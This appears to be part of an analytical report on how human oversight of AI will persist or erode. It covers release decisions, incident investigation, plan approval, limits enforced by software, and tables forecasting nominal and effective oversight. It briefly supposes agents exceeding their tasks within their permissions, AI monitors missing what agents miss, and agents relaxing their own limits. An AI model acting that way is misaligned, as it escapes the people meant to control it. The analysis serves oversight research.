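Executives will probably keep deciding whether to release major AI models. Companies release only a few a year, so executives have time to think about each one. Liability is another reason to keep the decision human, because shareholders, courts and governments will want to know who made it. The main weakness of this oversight is that executives rely on tests and summaries that AI increasingly helps to produce. They also have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

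Outside reviewers help with the evidence but seldom control when a model is released. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report in May, when the model was already on sale. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review could improve the company's argument without delaying the release. The release decision also comes late, because companies use new models internally first. Bodkin and colleagues point out that some recent incidents involved models the public could not yet use.

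### Investigating incidents

Investigators have more time than anyone who watches a running system. The NTSB, for instance, took about 20 months to finish its report on the Dali. Investigators also have an advantage over reviewers because they know something went wrong and can work backwards from the damage.

Human overseers will still need software to search the records. At OpenAI's October rate of 46 agent hours per researcher per day, a team of 100 would generate 23,000 hours of agent work in a five-day week. Anthropic has already used a model to grade the severity of any harm in flagged coding sessions. This is efficient, but the grader, like any AI monitor, may miss the same problems the agent misses.

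Liability is the main reason people still investigate AI incidents, since courts need to establish what managers knew and whether they acted reasonably. The investigators' independence is less secure. A state body usually investigates an airliner crash, but AI companies have largely investigated their own incidents and chosen what to publish.

### Setting goals and limits

People can set goals for an AI working at almost any speed, because one instruction may cover hours or months of work. They also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they still show that users read the plans.

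A limit works best when software outside the agent enforces it. An agent without network access cannot publish a company's data, however it interprets its instructions. A broad instruction such as "improve the training process" leaves much more room for error, and an agent can exceed the task while staying within its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automatic restrictions should keep activity within limits that people can assess, so that people can reserve their attention for decisions with large consequences. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted similar safeguards before granting more autonomy, and more than half of their answers were requests for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

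Owners and governments want AI to serve their own purposes, so people would keep this role even if none of the five explanations applied. Competition could still weaken the limits they set. That is one reason Anthropic wants a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together, as The Next Web reports.

### Forecasts

An employer could cheaply test whether its overseers are effective by planting 300 harmless errors in their normal work. This would measure the share of errors they catch to within about six percentage points. Employers have little incentive to run such a test, because a poor result would discredit a safeguard that already satisfies the regulator, the insurer and the customer. As a result, a person can remain in charge long after losing the ability to do the job.

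The forecasts in both tables are inferences from the older jobs and current practice, on the assumption that AI keeps improving without a deliberate slowdown and governments pass no major new oversight laws. The first table covers nominal oversight.

| Role | Forecast | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed actions | Through 2030, clinicians approve most new prescriptions in the US and EU | A national regulator lets software start treatments alone, or large insurers cover this at ordinary rates |
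| Watching agents | By the end of 2027, most coding sessions run without a person approving each risky action | A leading developer makes manual approval the default again |
| Code and research | By the end of 2028, at least one leading laboratory drops human approval for most code changes | Every leading laboratory still requires it |
| Model release | Through 2030, executives approve every major release | A laboratory lets an AI system approve its successor |
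| Incidents | Through 2030, people sign official findings | A regulator accepts a report that no person has reviewed |
| Goals and limits | Through 2030, people set them, including for nuclear use | A laboratory lets agents relax their own limits, or a state delegates nuclear launch |

The second covers effective oversight.

| Role | Forecast | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed actions | Through 2030, clinicians who see only the software's output miss most of its serious errors | They catch most planted errors in ordinary work |
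| Watching agents | Through 2028, automated checks catch more dangerous actions than people do | People do better in a trial on their own projects |
| Code and research | By the end of 2027, staff at leading laboratories cannot explain important parts of much of the work they approve | Independent audits find that they can |
| Model release | Through 2028, outside reviewers rarely delay a major release | They delay two or more in a year |
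| Incidents | Through 2028, investigators with complete logs usually find the cause | Several serious incidents remain unexplained after a year |
| Goals and limits | Through 2028, limits enforced by separate software hold better than written instructions | Agents break both about equally often |

The forecast about dropping code review is among the least certain, because one serious accident traced to unreviewed code could reverse the trend. The forecast about prescriptions depends heavily on insurers, who have long records for doctors and short ones for software. If a few years of claims show that software makes fewer costly mistakes alone than with a doctor approving its work, insurers could charge more for the doctor's involvement. Liability, which has so far helped people keep this role, would then become a reason to remove them from it.
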